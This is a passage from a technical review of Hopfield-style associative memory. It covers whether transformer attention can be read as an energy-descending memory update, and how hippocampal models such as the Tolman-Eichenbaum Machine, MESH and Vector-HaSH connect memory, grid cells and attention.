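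Hoover, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features*, tried to fit a dense associative memory into a fixed number of weights. They pass each pattern through a large set of randomly chosen sine and cosine functions, so that the dot product of two transformed patterns approximates the exponential of the original patterns' similarity. The network can then discard the originals and keep only the sum of the transformed patterns, a vector T whose length stays the same as memories are added.

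The approximation becomes less accurate as β grows, but separating many similar patterns requires a large β. A network of fixed size therefore loses accuracy as the number of similar patterns it must separate increases. With 500 stored patterns and queries close to them, the error in the energy at β = 50 was about 10 times as large as at β = 30 and 100 times as large as at β = 10. With β of at least 40 and patterns of at least 100 numbers, extra random functions did not help, and the network's energies were almost random. In one successful test, the team stored 20 colour images of 12,288 numbers each in a vector of 200,000 numbers, about 20% fewer than the images contain.

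Theorists are now working out the capacity of such compressed memories. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) returns to the older method of adding key-value pairs into one matrix, but first passes the keys through a finite set of random functions. The choice of functions determines how much the stored pairs interfere with one another, and this crosstalk limits capacity, as it did in 1982. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons, whereas the capacity of Krotov and Hopfield's earlier version grew at most linearly. The network has far more stable states than weights, so most of those states cannot be arbitrary patterns that someone chose to store.

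## How well does the Hopfield account describe real transformers?

The proof that attention is a Hopfield update covers a single softmax operation whose keys are also its values. A transformer stacks many layers, each with several attention operations and a feedforward network, and it normally runs through the stack once per prediction. Some of these differences do little to weaken the account, because researchers have built transformers that have an energy function and still work well. Others remove the process of settling into a stored pattern, which makes a Hopfield network a memory.

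### Separate queries, keys and values

Ramsauer and colleagues first define each value as a linear transformation of its key, so the network retrieves a stored key and then transforms it. To get the standard transformer, they replace the product of the key and value matrices with one independent value matrix. Two tokens with the same key can then return different values, and the output is no longer a step on the Hopfield energy landscape.

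Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, worked out which restrictions bring the energy back. They also included two standard features that the original proof leaves out. Transformers run several attention operations side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices. They also have residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. For a token with state x that can attend to the tokens h_j, the energy is

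E(x) = −τ Σ_heads log Σ_j exp( (W_Q x) · (W_K h_j) / τ )

Each head has its own query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K, and τ is √d_k. Because W_Q multiplies x inside the exponential, its transpose appears in the slope, where it maps a weighted sum of keys back to the dimension of x. One downhill step of size 1 is therefore exactly multi-head attention with a residual connection, provided that each head uses W_K as its value matrix and the transpose of W_Q as its output matrix.

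These restrictions seem to do little harm to performance. Xu and colleagues trained language models of around a hundred million parameters with them, and the restricted layers could match standard ones of the same dimensions while using fewer parameters. This shows that a transformer can be built to descend an energy, but not that ordinary transformers do. Ordinary transformers learn the four matrices separately, so *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks* (2024) treats self-attention as an asymmetric Hopfield network, the kind for which Hopfield's proof fails.

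The restricted version also has no attractors of its own. Its energy lacks the quadratic term that kept the state from growing in Ramsauer's network, so the energy has no minimum. Each step lowers the energy, but repeated steps would make x grow without limit unless something rescaled it. A smaller difficulty is that Llama-style models rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position, which complicates the energy. Xu and colleagues therefore used a simpler method, adjusting the scores according to the distance between tokens.

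### One step instead of settling

Ramsauer and colleagues respond to the objection that a transformer layer never settles into a fixed point by arguing that one update is often enough. They prove an upper bound on the distance to the fixed point after one update. The bound shrinks exponentially with β times the pattern's separation, but it also contains a factor that grows with the square of the number of patterns.

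Suppose an ordinary transformer has 512 random keys of 64 numbers with variance 1, and β = 1/8. A key unrelated to all the others has a separation of about 64. For a query that starts exactly at that key, the theorem guarantees only that one update multiplies the distance by no more than about 1,400, so it doesn't promise any improvement. The keys' squared length would have to at least double before it did. Retrieval works better than the bound suggests, since a query identical to one of these random keys gives it about 78% of the weight. Learned keys can be longer than these, which helps, or more alike, which hurts.

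A stronger reply is that settling would sometimes be a mistake. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, gave a network a prompt of clean samples from an unknown distribution, followed by one more sample with noise added. The network had to estimate the clean version of the last sample. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and all the clean samples have the same length, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error approaches

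Σ_t x_t exp(x_t · q / σ²) / Σ_t exp(x_t · q / σ²)

as the number of samples grows. Here x_t are the clean samples and q is the noisy one, so this is softmax attention with β = 1/σ².

One-layer networks trained from random weights on prompts with 500 clean vectors of 16 numbers each came close to the theoretical minimum error. Their learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity matrix, as the formula predicts. The match was looser for clustered data, where the learned β was about 5 and the formula for very tight clusters gives 10.

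One update can give the best estimate, as the earlier example with three stored patterns and β = 1 shows. There, one update moved the query to (0.46, 0.31) and many took it to (0, 0.44). If the true vector is equally likely to be any of the three patterns and the noise has variance 1, (0.46, 0.31) is the best possible estimate. Further updates make it worse because they gradually discard the query. Smart and colleagues found the same with points on a circle and heavy noise.

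This supports using one step but weakens the case for attractors. Smart and colleagues derived the best estimate from Bayes' rule and only afterwards described the same calculation in terms of an energy. Their networks also had only one layer, which leaves open whether several layers could carry out several useful steps on a harder problem.

### When the stored patterns move

In a Hopfield network, the memories stay fixed while the state moves towards one of them. In self-attention, every token supplies both a query and a key, so each layer changes the stored patterns as well as the states.

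In *Energy Transformer*, Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) designed a network whose updates lower a single energy even though the keys change. Its attention energy is a sum of one term per token. Each token appears as a query in its own term and as a key in the other tokens' terms, so gradient descent on the energy gives its update two parts. One part comes from the tokens it attends to, as in ordinary attention. The other comes from the tokens that attend to it, and ordinary attention lacks this part. Without it, repeated updates need not lower the energy.

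The Energy Transformer needs other changes too. A standard feedforward network multiplies each token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the Energy Transformer, the second matrix must be the transpose of the first, which makes the feedforward network a Hopfield network with its own stored patterns. Attention and the feedforward step run in parallel rather than one after the other, and a single block runs repeatedly in place of a stack of different layers.

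Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, does not undermine the Hopfield account. It has the same role as the rising firing-rate curve in Hopfield's 1984 network, because moving the raw vector in some direction never moves the normalised vector the opposite way.

Hoover and colleagues trained the network to fill in photographs with half of their patches hidden, and after 12 steps it produced plausible fur and object boundaries in images it had not seen. It also detected anomalies in graphs well. Each layer of a conventional transformer has its own matrices, so if each layer is a downhill step, each step is on a different energy landscape. Even if all the layers shared their matrices, Hoover and colleagues see no reason to expect the transformer to reach a fixed point.

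Causal masking in language models raises a further problem. It lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so that the model has no access to the words it has to predict. The second push of the Energy Transformer would carry information from later tokens back to earlier ones, so a language model cannot use it.

*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by giving every token its own energy, which depends on that token and those before it. The first token depends on no other, so it can settle by itself. The second token's energy landscape is then fixed, so that token settles next, and so on along the text. A token's energy can rise while the tokens before it are still settling.

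With layer normalisation, Dehmamy and colleagues can guarantee that the energy eventually falls only if the step size in each direction is a constant times the scale that the normalisation applies there. NRGPT worked well on nested arithmetic problems and could model Shakespeare and web text, and it may be more resistant to overfitting. But the settings that make it descend its energy did not necessarily give the best performance. If transformers worked well because they descend an energy, one would expect these settings to help.

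### Where a transformer keeps what it knows

A 1982 Hopfield network stores memories in its connections, but the "stored patterns" of self-attention are the tokens of the current text and last only as long as that text is being processed. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers* (2022) raises this objection and points out a partial exception in the original transformer, a translation model. The part that writes the translation also attends to the encoded source sentence, whose patterns stay fixed while the queries change. These patterns still last for only one sentence.

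Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, stores its context the way classical associative memories do. It drops the softmax, so instead of keeping every key and value, the network can add the outer product of each key and value to a single matrix and multiply each new query by that matrix. This matrix is the grid of crossing lines that McNaughton and Morris used, with graded numbers instead of ones and zeros, and it has the same crosstalk.

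Lasting knowledge must be in the trained weights. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Hippocampus*, review two hypotheses about which weights hold it. According to the first, feedforward layers store facts as key-value memories. A feedforward layer computes

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

where K and V are learned matrices that do not change with the text. This has the same layout as attention, with f in place of softmax. Mor Geva and colleagues found in 2021 that individual keys respond to kinds of text that people can recognise, and that each value favours particular next words.

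The second hypothesis gives attention a larger role in storing knowledge. In one supporting experiment, researchers found a small set of attention heads related to factual accuracy in the language model Alpaca. Shifting the activity of these heads made the model more truthful. This shows that the heads affect whether the model expresses a fact, but not that they store it.

Experiments that block parts of a network suggest that when a model completes a sentence about a person or place, early feedforward layers add information about the subject to its token, and attention in later layers then extracts the attribute needed. Recalling a fact therefore takes several different operations in sequence and does not correspond to a single Hopfield update.

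The feedforward layers also use the wrong kind of function for an exponential memory. Many use ReLU, which leaves positive scores unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In an energy-based network, ReLU corresponds to an energy that squares the positive overlaps, which is close to Hopfield's 1982 energy. The feedforward layers, which seem to hold most of a transformer's facts, therefore resemble the old network more than the modern one. One possible explanation, from a 2025 study that Jia and colleagues cite, is that a less precise function lets several unrelated facts share the same keys. Another study in their review found that the number of facts a language model can memorise grows linearly with its size.

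### What attention heads do

Ramsauer and colleagues also looked for Hopfield fixed points in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that learned by filling in missing words. For each head, they counted how many tokens it takes to reach 90% of the softmax weight, starting with the largest weights. They took the median over many texts and sorted the heads into four classes. For a text of 512 tokens, the classes are:

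| Class | Tokens that hold 90% of the weight | Where common in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| I, very large | More than 256 | First layer |
| II, large | 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| III, medium | 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| IV, small | 16 or fewer | Layers 6 to 8 |

They interpreted class I as averaging over nearly everything, class IV as retrieving one or a few patterns, and the classes between as metastable states. Because the heads in class I hardly depend on the input, they proposed replacing them with fixed bell-shaped averages over position, which would need about 95 times fewer parameters. They also followed a smaller BERT during training. Heads in its middle layers often moved into class IV after 9,000 to 10,000 steps, when the model's error dropped sharply, and then changed little.

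These measurements describe how widely a head spreads its attention. They do not show that BERT has metastable states, because a metastable state is a point where repeated updates settle, and BERT updates once. In the example with β = 1, the weights in the first update favoured the first pattern, but the fixed point was closest to the second.

Later work showed that a head can focus narrowly without retrieving anything. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first few in a text, that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. They attributed this to the softmax, whose weights must sum to one, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. By the 90% measure, a head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token belongs in class IV, along with heads that focus on the one relevant word.

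Induction heads are a better example of memory lookup. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described them in detail in 2022. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, an induction head attends to "Lovelace" and makes it a more likely next word. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next one, so the key at "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it. The query from the second "Ada" matches that key, and the induction head retrieves the value at "Lovelace".

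This is associative recall from a cue, but it is heteroassociative and does not settle into an attractor. If the network fed the result back as the next query, it would retrieve whatever followed "Lovelace" and continue through the text, much like the networks that Hopfield and others built to replay sequences.

### Has the energy made new predictions?

Statisticians have a simpler description of attention that needs no energy, called kernel regression. To predict a value at a new point, it averages the known values, giving more weight to nearby points. With a Gaussian kernel, the weight of a key k for a query q is proportional to exp(−|k − q|² / 2h²), where h sets how far the average reaches. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, show that if all queries and keys have length 1, then ½|k − q|² = 1 − k · q, and the weights become

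softmax(k · q / h²)

The transformer's scaling corresponds to a kernel width h with h² = √d_k, which makes h about 2.8 for keys of 64 numbers. If queries and keys had length 1, they could never be more than 2 apart, so the kernel would be almost flat and the largest weight could be at most 1.28 times the smallest. Real transformers can focus sharply because they learn longer queries and keys.

Kernel regression fits several features of transformers that the Hopfield account fits less naturally. It keeps values separate from keys, computes its output in one pass, and treats leaving out later tokens as simply removing some data points. However, it assumes that queries and keys are the same kind of vector, whereas ordinary transformers learn a different projection for each. An architecture called Memory Mosaics meets this assumption by using one vector for both.

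The Hopfield and kernel descriptions often lead to the same results. Santos and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with kernels that fall to exactly zero at some distance, and obtained sparse forms of attention that ignore irrelevant tokens. In Memory Mosaics, these performed competitively on language modelling and on texts longer than those in training. But some of the same functions had already appeared in work on Hopfield energies, so their success favours neither description. The BERT classes do not distinguish the two either, because the number of tokens that share the weight is equally a measure of kernel width.

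Even the limit of about 3,000 random keys for the original transformer's attention follows from the softmax weights alone, without an energy.

The energy matters when a network updates repeatedly, because it determines how many fixed points there are, which starting states lead to each, and how noise affects the descent. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) adds random noise to the downhill steps, so that a network can sample new patterns without training, instead of only retrieving stored ones. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) proposes electrical hardware for a causal version of the Energy Transformer. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) uses NRGPT's energy for each word to predict how hard people find it to read. These new uses of the energy depend on networks built or modified to have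 one, and do not test whether ordinary language models behave like attractor networks.

Text diffusion models come closer to such a test. They start with random tokens and revise the whole sequence over many steps, applying the same transformer weights at each step. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained 162 of these models in three sizes, on between 0.01% and 100% of a text dataset. He then replaced some of the tokens in a sequence with random ones and counted how many of the original tokens the model restored.

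Models trained on little text restored their training sequences perfectly, as if each sequence were at the bottom of its own basin. Models trained on more text restored fewer tokens from training sequences and more from sequences outside the training set, until the two rates were equal. Larger models needed more text to reach this point. Pham concludes that training alone can form basins, without an explicit energy function.

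The associative-memory view suggested this experiment, while kernel regression alone gives no reason to measure basins. The results for unseen sequences are ambiguous, however, because a model that is good at predicting words would also restore many of them, as Pham acknowledges. The finding may not carry over to ordinary language models. They also receive their own output as input, but they add tokens to the end of a text without revising earlier ones.

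## How do cognitive-map models connect memory with attention?

To link attention to the hippocampus, we need a model of the hippocampus that retrieves memories by a similar formula, and the best candidates are models of cognitive maps. To find its way, an animal has to keep track of where it is and remember what it found at each place. If the position serves as a key and what the animal found there as a value, remembering becomes a lookup like the one in attention.

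### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) trained a network called TEM to predict its next observation. The network is named after the psychologist Edward Tolman, who proposed that animals have cognitive maps, and the neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum, who studied how the hippocampus links related memories.

The network moves around a graph, which is a set of places joined by links. At each step it receives the object at its current place and the action that took it there, and it has to predict the next object. Each place gets a random object, and objects can repeat, so an object alone does not reveal the place. The network trains on many graphs with the same kind of layout but different objects, so the only knowledge that carries over is how moves combine, for example that going north, east, south and then west leads back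 to the start. Once it has learned this, it needs to visit each place only once to predict what lies at the end of every link. In a graph of 19 places and 42 links, a path of 18 steps is enough.

The same task covers family trees, where the actions are relations such as "parent" and "sibling". Given that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, the trained network answered that Fran is Bob's niece.

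TEM represents position and object separately. The position code, g, changes with each action a:

g_(t+1) = σ(g_t W_a)

W_a is a matrix of connection strengths for that action, and σ is a nonlinear function. Gradual training sets these matrices, which are the same in every environment. They must produce different codes for different places, and the same code for a given place whichever route led there. This extends path integration to any structure in which moves combine by rules. In a family tree, the matrix for "uncle" must have the same effect as "father" followed by "brother", but a different effect from "brother" followed by "father".

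To form a memory, TEM multiplies every element of the object code x by every element of g. The result is a long vector p, in which each unit is active only if both its object input and its position input are active. TEM then stores p in a matrix M by Hebbian learning:

M = Σ_τ p_τᵀ p_τ

The sum runs over all past steps τ in the current environment, and each environment has its own M. This is Hopfield's outer-product rule without the scaling. Whittington and colleagues identify g with the medial entorhinal cortex, x with the lateral entorhinal cortex, and p with the hippocampus.

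For a prediction, TEM first updates g as if it had already taken the next step. It turns the new g into a query q that leaves the object open, and repeats

q ← σ(q M)

until the activity settles into a stored p. Adding up the units of p that belong to each object gives the prediction. The network can also work in the other direction, from an object to the places where it has met that object, which lets landmarks correct the errors that build up in path integration.

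After training on open two-dimensional spaces, many units of g fired in lattices of several spacings, like grid cells. Others fired in parallel stripes, like the band cells that some researchers have reported in the entorhinal cortex. These units kept their patterns in new environments, while the units of p behaved like place cells and changed where they fired. When the simulated animal preferred to stay near walls or approach objects, g also developed units like border cells, which fire along walls, and object-vector cells, which fire at a set distance and direction from any object.

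TEM also predicts that a place cell's firing location in a different room depends on its grid input, whereas neuroscientists had generally thought that the location changed at random. If a place cell needs its grid input to fire, its firing location can move only to spots where that input is active, though these may be at a different peak of the grid lattice. The team tested this on two existing datasets of place cells and grid cells recorded simultaneously in the same animals. For each pair, they measured the grid cell's firing at the place cell's peak in each of two environments, then correlated the two measurements across pairs. The correlation was 0.32 for 115 pairs in rats and 0.27 for 64 pairs in mice, both higher than chance, and 0.31 in the trained network.

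The result supports the idea that the hippocampus binds position to content. It doesn't show how the hippocampus retrieves the bound memory, and other models in which grid cells drive place cells predict the same result.

### One step of recall as attention

The connection with attention comes from writing out TEM's recall in full. Whittington and colleagues took one step of the update and left out σ. Because M is a sum of products, the step becomes

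q M = Σ_τ (q · p_τ) p_τ

Each stored memory comes back in proportion to its dot product with the query. Since each p is itself a product of a position and an object, most of the expression cancels down. Reading out the object then gives

x_retrieved = Σ_τ s_τ (g_t · g_τ) x_τ

where g_t is the current position code, and g_τ and x_τ are the position and object at a past step. The factor s_τ is the sum of the elements of g_τ times the sum of the elements of x_τ. Whittington and colleagues expect training to make s_τ nearly equal for all memories, because otherwise some would come back too readily. If it is a constant α, the whole calculation is

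α g_t Gᵀ X, compared with softmax(g_t Gᵀ / √d_k) X

The current position is the query, the past positions (the rows of G) are the keys, and the objects encountered there (the rows of X) are the values.

The softmax can make recall more selective. Suppose the network stored a cat at position (2, 1) and a dog at (1, 2), and has now returned to (2, 1). The dot products are 5 for the cat and 4 for the dog, so one linear step returns a blend of 56% cat and 44% dog. A softmax with β = 3 gives the cat 95% of the weight.

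TEM sharpened the blend of memories by repeating the retrieval step with a nonlinear function until one memory remained. The derivation drops both the repetition and the nonlinearity, which made the memory an attractor network, and the transformer version uses a softmax instead. The algebra therefore matches TEM only with linear attention, which has no softmax. The type of memory also changes. TEM stores whole conjunctions of object and position autoassociatively, but the rewritten form keeps only heteroassociative recall, such as recalling an object from a position.

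TEM adds all its memories into M, whose size stays fixed, while attention keeps a separate copy of every past position and object.

### A transformer that learns its own positions

Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so a transformer needs a code for the position of each token. The original transformer used fixed sine and cosine waves that mark places along a line of text. Whittington and colleagues built a transformer version of TEM, called TEM-t, with three modifications:

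- The queries and keys come only from the position codes and use the same learned matrix, and the values come only from the objects.
- The network can look up only past steps, so its memory fills as it explores.
- Each position code comes from the previous one through a learned matrix for the action taken, by the same rule that updates g in TEM.

The third change replaces a fixed list of positions with path integration. When Whittington and colleagues trained TEM-t on the spatial task, its position codes developed patterns like those of grid cells and band cells. They suggest that position codes in other tasks could also reflect the task's structure. For language, they think this structure would be grammar, but they did not test this idea.

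TEM-t, the transformer version of TEM, needed far fewer examples than TEM to predict correctly across links it had never used, and each training update took less time. However, the comparison stopped at 20,000 updates, and the original TEM could take up to 50,000 to train fully. The researchers also ran TEM from its original code without optimising it for speed, and they say they can't claim the comparison was fair. The comparison shows that TEM-t is practical, but it's poor evidence about which model is closer to the brain.

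TEM-t solved the task with one lookup, so the task does not require a network that settles. However, neither network's inputs contained noise, and TEM's simulations used exact objects and actions, which leaves an attractor little to correct. Damaged cues would better test whether a single softmax step can replace repeated updates.

The softmax also changes the model's account of place cells. In TEM, a place cell is a conjunction of one position input and one object input. For TEM-t, Whittington and colleagues propose that each place cell holds the softmax weight of one stored memory. Such a cell fires near one spot, and that spot changes at random in a new environment. But the 2020 analysis had found that place cells' firing locations do not change at random. To explain this, Whittington and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus also contains cells that receive a copy of the position code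 and keep their relationship with grid cells.

TEM-t needs fewer cells than TEM when a memory links several brain areas. With 100 position units and 50 object units, TEM needs 5,000 conjunctive cells, and adding a third area with 20 units raises this to 100,000. TEM-t needs 170 input units for the three areas, plus one neuron for each memory. When there are many memories, most of its cells are memory neurons.

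### A fixed scaffold for memories

TEM has to learn its position code before its memory works well. Ila Fiete's group at MIT instead started with a predefined code and attached memories to it. *Content Addressable Memory Without Catastrophic Forgetting by Heteroassociation with a Fixed Scaffold* (Sharma, Chandra and Fiete, 2022) introduced MESH, a network designed to avoid the sudden collapse that overloading causes in Hopfield networks.

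MESH has three layers. In the small label layer, exactly k units are active at a time, so 18 units with k = 3 give 816 possible labels. Fixed random connections turn each label into a pattern in a larger hidden layer, and Hebbian connections lead back to the label. If the hidden layer is big enough, every label becomes a point attractor, and all the basins are the same size. The label and hidden layers together form the scaffold. The third layer, the feature layer, holds the contents of memories and learns connections to and from the hidden layer.

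Recall takes four steps. A damaged pattern in the feature layer activates a rough version of its hidden pattern, which activates the nearest label. The label restores the exact hidden pattern, which then rebuilds the content. Attractor dynamics select the label, which serves as an address, and heteroassociation retrieves the content stored there.

Separating these jobs explains why recall fades gradually. Let the columns of H be the hidden patterns of P memories, and let the columns of F be their contents. The learning rule sets the connections to F H⁺, where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that need not be square. The recalled contents, before the units turn them into +1 or −1, are therefore

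F H⁺ H

If the number of memories P is no larger than the number of hidden units N_H, then H⁺H is the identity matrix and the network recalls every memory exactly. With more memories, H⁺H preserves only N_H of the P dimensions. Its diagonal elements give the share of each memory that survives, and they sum to N_H, so the average share is N_H/P. The off-diagonal elements mix in parts of other memories. With 300 hidden units, the average share is 50% for 600 memories and 37% for 816.

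In a Hopfield network, errors feed back into the next update and cause more errors. In MESH, errors appear in the last step and don't feed back, so the scaffold still finds the right address when the recalled content is inexact.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with compressed pictures of clothes. With 300 hidden units, MESH recalled 300 pictures as accurately as the compression allowed, and its recall became gradually blurrier when it stored 550 and then 800. A trained network of the same size recalled 15 pictures, but its output quickly became unrecognisable as the team added more.

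The number of labels in MESH can grow exponentially with the number of units, but the number of synapses that learn still limits the total content it can store. The labels are fixed in advance, so they hold no information except which memory is which.

Sharma and colleagues point out that MESH has a key-value structure, with labels as keys and features as values. Its recall resembles attention with a very large β because it selects a single key. But MESH adds all its values into the same connections, as linear attention does, so they interfere with one another.

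### Grid cells as the scaffold

In *Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus*, Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) replaced the label layer with grid cells. They call the model Vector-HaSH, for vector hippocampal scaffolded heteroassociative memory. The grid cells form several modules, each with its own spacing, and attractor dynamics keep each module on its torus. In a small version, the modules repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps in each direction, so they have 9, 16 and 25 possible states. Together, these 50 cells have 9 × 16 × 25 = 3,600 joint states.

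In this model, connections from grid cells to the hippocampus are random and fixed. Connections from the hippocampus back to grid cells form once through Hebbian-type learning, perhaps early in life, and then stay fixed. Only the connections between the hippocampus and the rest of the cortex keep changing with learning. Once the hippocampus has enough cells, every combination of grid-module states becomes an attractor. The number of cells needed grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows exponentially. Chandra and colleagues estimate that ten modules with 100 states each would give about 10²⁰ attractors, using on the order of a thousand cells in all.

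In MESH, the return connections have to learn from essentially all the labels, but in Vector-HaSH, learning from a small continuous patch of grid states makes all the others stable too. A young animal could therefore set up the scaffold for life by exploring one small space. This generalization depends on the regular layout of the grid states, and shuffling the grid patterns almost eliminated it.

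Each new room starts at a random combination of grid states, so different rooms rarely overlap in the huge set of possible states. The simulated animal learned 11 rooms in sequence and could still work out its position in every room from the landmarks, without rehearsing the earlier ones. Its recall of the landmarks became less detailed, at the gradual rate expected from the argument about H⁺H. It could also predict landmarks along a path it had never taken, because path integration gives the same grid state for a place whichever way the animal reaches it.

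### Episodes and memory palaces

An episode is a sequence of events, and networks like the one Hopfield tried in 1982 store it by making each pattern trigger the next. Chandra and colleagues trained such a network on a long sequence, and it failed after about 50 steps. When grid cells helped clean up each pattern, it lasted about 100 steps. A third version, in which each hippocampal state triggered the next full grid state, failed after about 30.

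The solution was to store less at each step. Grid cells already have a mechanism that shifts their activity in response to a velocity signal, so the network needs to store only which way to shift, which is two numbers, instead of a pattern across all the grid cells. With 275 grid cells, 500 hippocampal cells and a network of 250 units to supply the shifts, the model recalled a sequence of 14,000 states. Widening the range of possible shifts, so that each one contained more information, reduced the number of shifts the model recalled correctly.

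When an animal walks through a room, its movements shift the grid state. In an episode with no spatial content, such as a conversation, the network can follow an arbitrary path through the grid states and attach an event to each. This is one possible explanation for why damage to the hippocampus affects both navigation and memory for events. Long episodes lose detail, but the order of events remains accurate because it depends only on the scaffold.

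The model also suggests how memory palaces work. In this technique, people memorise a list by imagining the items along a familiar route. The model may recall a landmark inaccurately, but it recalls it the same way every time. Chandra and colleagues used these recalled landmarks as a second scaffold and attached new items to them, which the model then recalled almost perfectly.

Several findings could refute Vector-HaSH. Chandra and colleagues name three:

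- Synapses from grid cells to the hippocampus change faster than those in the opposite direction.
- Damage to grid cells leaves memory for episodes intact.
- Grid activity differs between imagining a childhood home and using the same home as a memory palace.

Vector-HaSH needs a closed loop in which the hippocampal cells that a grid state activates excite the same grid cells again. But the entorhinal cells that project to the hippocampus are mainly in the upper layers, and the return fibres end in the deep layers. The loop therefore also needs a connection from the deep layers to the upper ones, and researchers have not yet shown that this connection is as precise as the model requires.

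### Learned codes and fixed codes

TEM and Vector-HaSH both bind a reusable position code to particular contents, but they get the code differently. TEM learns it from experience, so the code can match the structure of whatever the network has explored, including a family tree. Vector-HaSH always uses grid states as its code.

This lets Vector-HaSH's grid cells fire in a regular pattern from the first steps in a new room, even in the dark. Chandra and colleagues object that TEM and similar models need sensory input to form a representation of a new environment, and that their codes may not look like grids. Recordings of real grid cells tend to support a fixed code, since pairs of cells keep the same offset in new rooms and during sleep.

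A fixed two-dimensional code can't capture every kind of structure. On a grid, going north and then east leads to the same place as going east and then north. Order matters in a family, where your father's brother is your uncle but your brother's father is your father. Shifts across a grid can store a route through a family tree one step at a time, but the network can't use the rules of shifting to infer relations it hasn't encountered. TEM can, because its matrices don't have to commute, so applying them in a different order can give a different result.

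TEM and Vector-HaSH could be right about different cells. The TEM team expected correlations between entorhinal cells to change when the structure of a task changes, but noted that correlations between grid cells are very stable. They therefore suggested that separate entorhinal cells might represent the task. Vector-HaSH predicts instead that grid cells themselves will fire periodically as an animal moves through an abstract sequence. Recording the same grid cells in a room and in a task with a tree-like structure would help distinguish these possibilities.

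The fixed scaffold may also need to be less rigid. *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* models grid maps that break into pieces during learning. Its model starts from Vector-HaSH, but changes how the synapses from the hippocampus to the grid cells learn and adds plasticity on a second timescale.

Even if grid cells are the scaffold, memory might not explain their hexagonal pattern. *Are Grid Cells Hexagonal for Performance or by Convenience?* (2024), a study inspired by MESH and Vector-HaSH, found that square grids did about as well as hexagonal ones on image recognition and simulated paths.

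### Grid cells in trained networks

TEM belongs to a line of research in which networks develop grid-like units that nobody built in. Many researchers took this as evidence that the brain has grid cells because they solve the same problem the networks were trained on. In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to track their position and found grid-like units, though the grids were often square. Ben Sorscher and colleagues later obtained hexagonal grids.

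In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete objected in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. Sorscher and colleagues replied, and the critics responded in two more papers. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, though Whittington led the work on TEM and so is hardly neutral.

One complaint was that grid cells appear only when researchers tune the settings carefully. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had already reported that hexagonal patterns needed a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each training update, and that a higher learning rate produced square grids instead. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) found grid-like units in every network, whatever its random starting weights. But one change to the setup cut the number of units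 that passed the usual test from 58 to 3, and another left none, while place cells still appeared. Dorrell and Whittington reply that sensitivity to settings is not a refutation, since the brain could use the settings that work.

They take the second complaint more seriously. Sorscher's networks had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, and the researchers chose the shape of those cells' firing fields. They used a difference of Gaussians, a central bump with a wider, shallower dip around it. Real place cells fit a plain bump better. The dip matters because it makes the target consist mostly of waves of one length, and the network learns that length. The strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is proportional to

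exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths of the bump and the dip, if the two have equal volume. At k = 0 this is zero, so very long waves disappear, and very short ones are weak too. If the bump has a width of 10 cm and the dip is twice as wide, the strongest waves are about 65 cm long. A plain bump has no such peak. The researchers' choice of target thus largely determined whether a grid appeared and how wide its spacing was. Many more realistic place cells do not produce grids in this framework.

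Dorrell and Whittington therefore concede that a good code for place cells of a special shape does not explain grid cells. They argue that a different set of requirements does. In their comparison, a code must distinguish positions with few neurons and without negative firing rates. Its best form then depends on two further choices:

| How the code is read | Without path integration | With path integration |
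|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

If neurons are plentiful, simple place cells do best in all four cases. Grid cells encode position alone inefficiently, because every cell in a module repeats its firing at the same spacing, so positions one repeat apart activate the same cells. The repetition helps with path integration, because when one cell in a module is active and the animal steps north, the cell that should activate next doesn't depend on where in the room the animal is.

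A requirement like TEM's, that one matrix per action must work everywhere, also favours periodic codes. Shifting a wave by a distance d mixes its sine and cosine in fixed proportions:

sin(k(x + d)) = cos(kd) sin(kx) + sin(kd) cos(kx)

The factors that contain d do not depend on the position x, so the same matrix updates the code at every position. If the update is linear, using the same matrix everywhere requires the code to consist of a small number of waves.

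The critics have also produced grid cells this way. In 2023 Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues trained a network with a matrix for each action and several further constraints, and it developed multiple grid-cell modules. This result supports the view that path integration combined with suitable constraints leads to grid cells, and confirms their original point that training a network to track its position is not enough.

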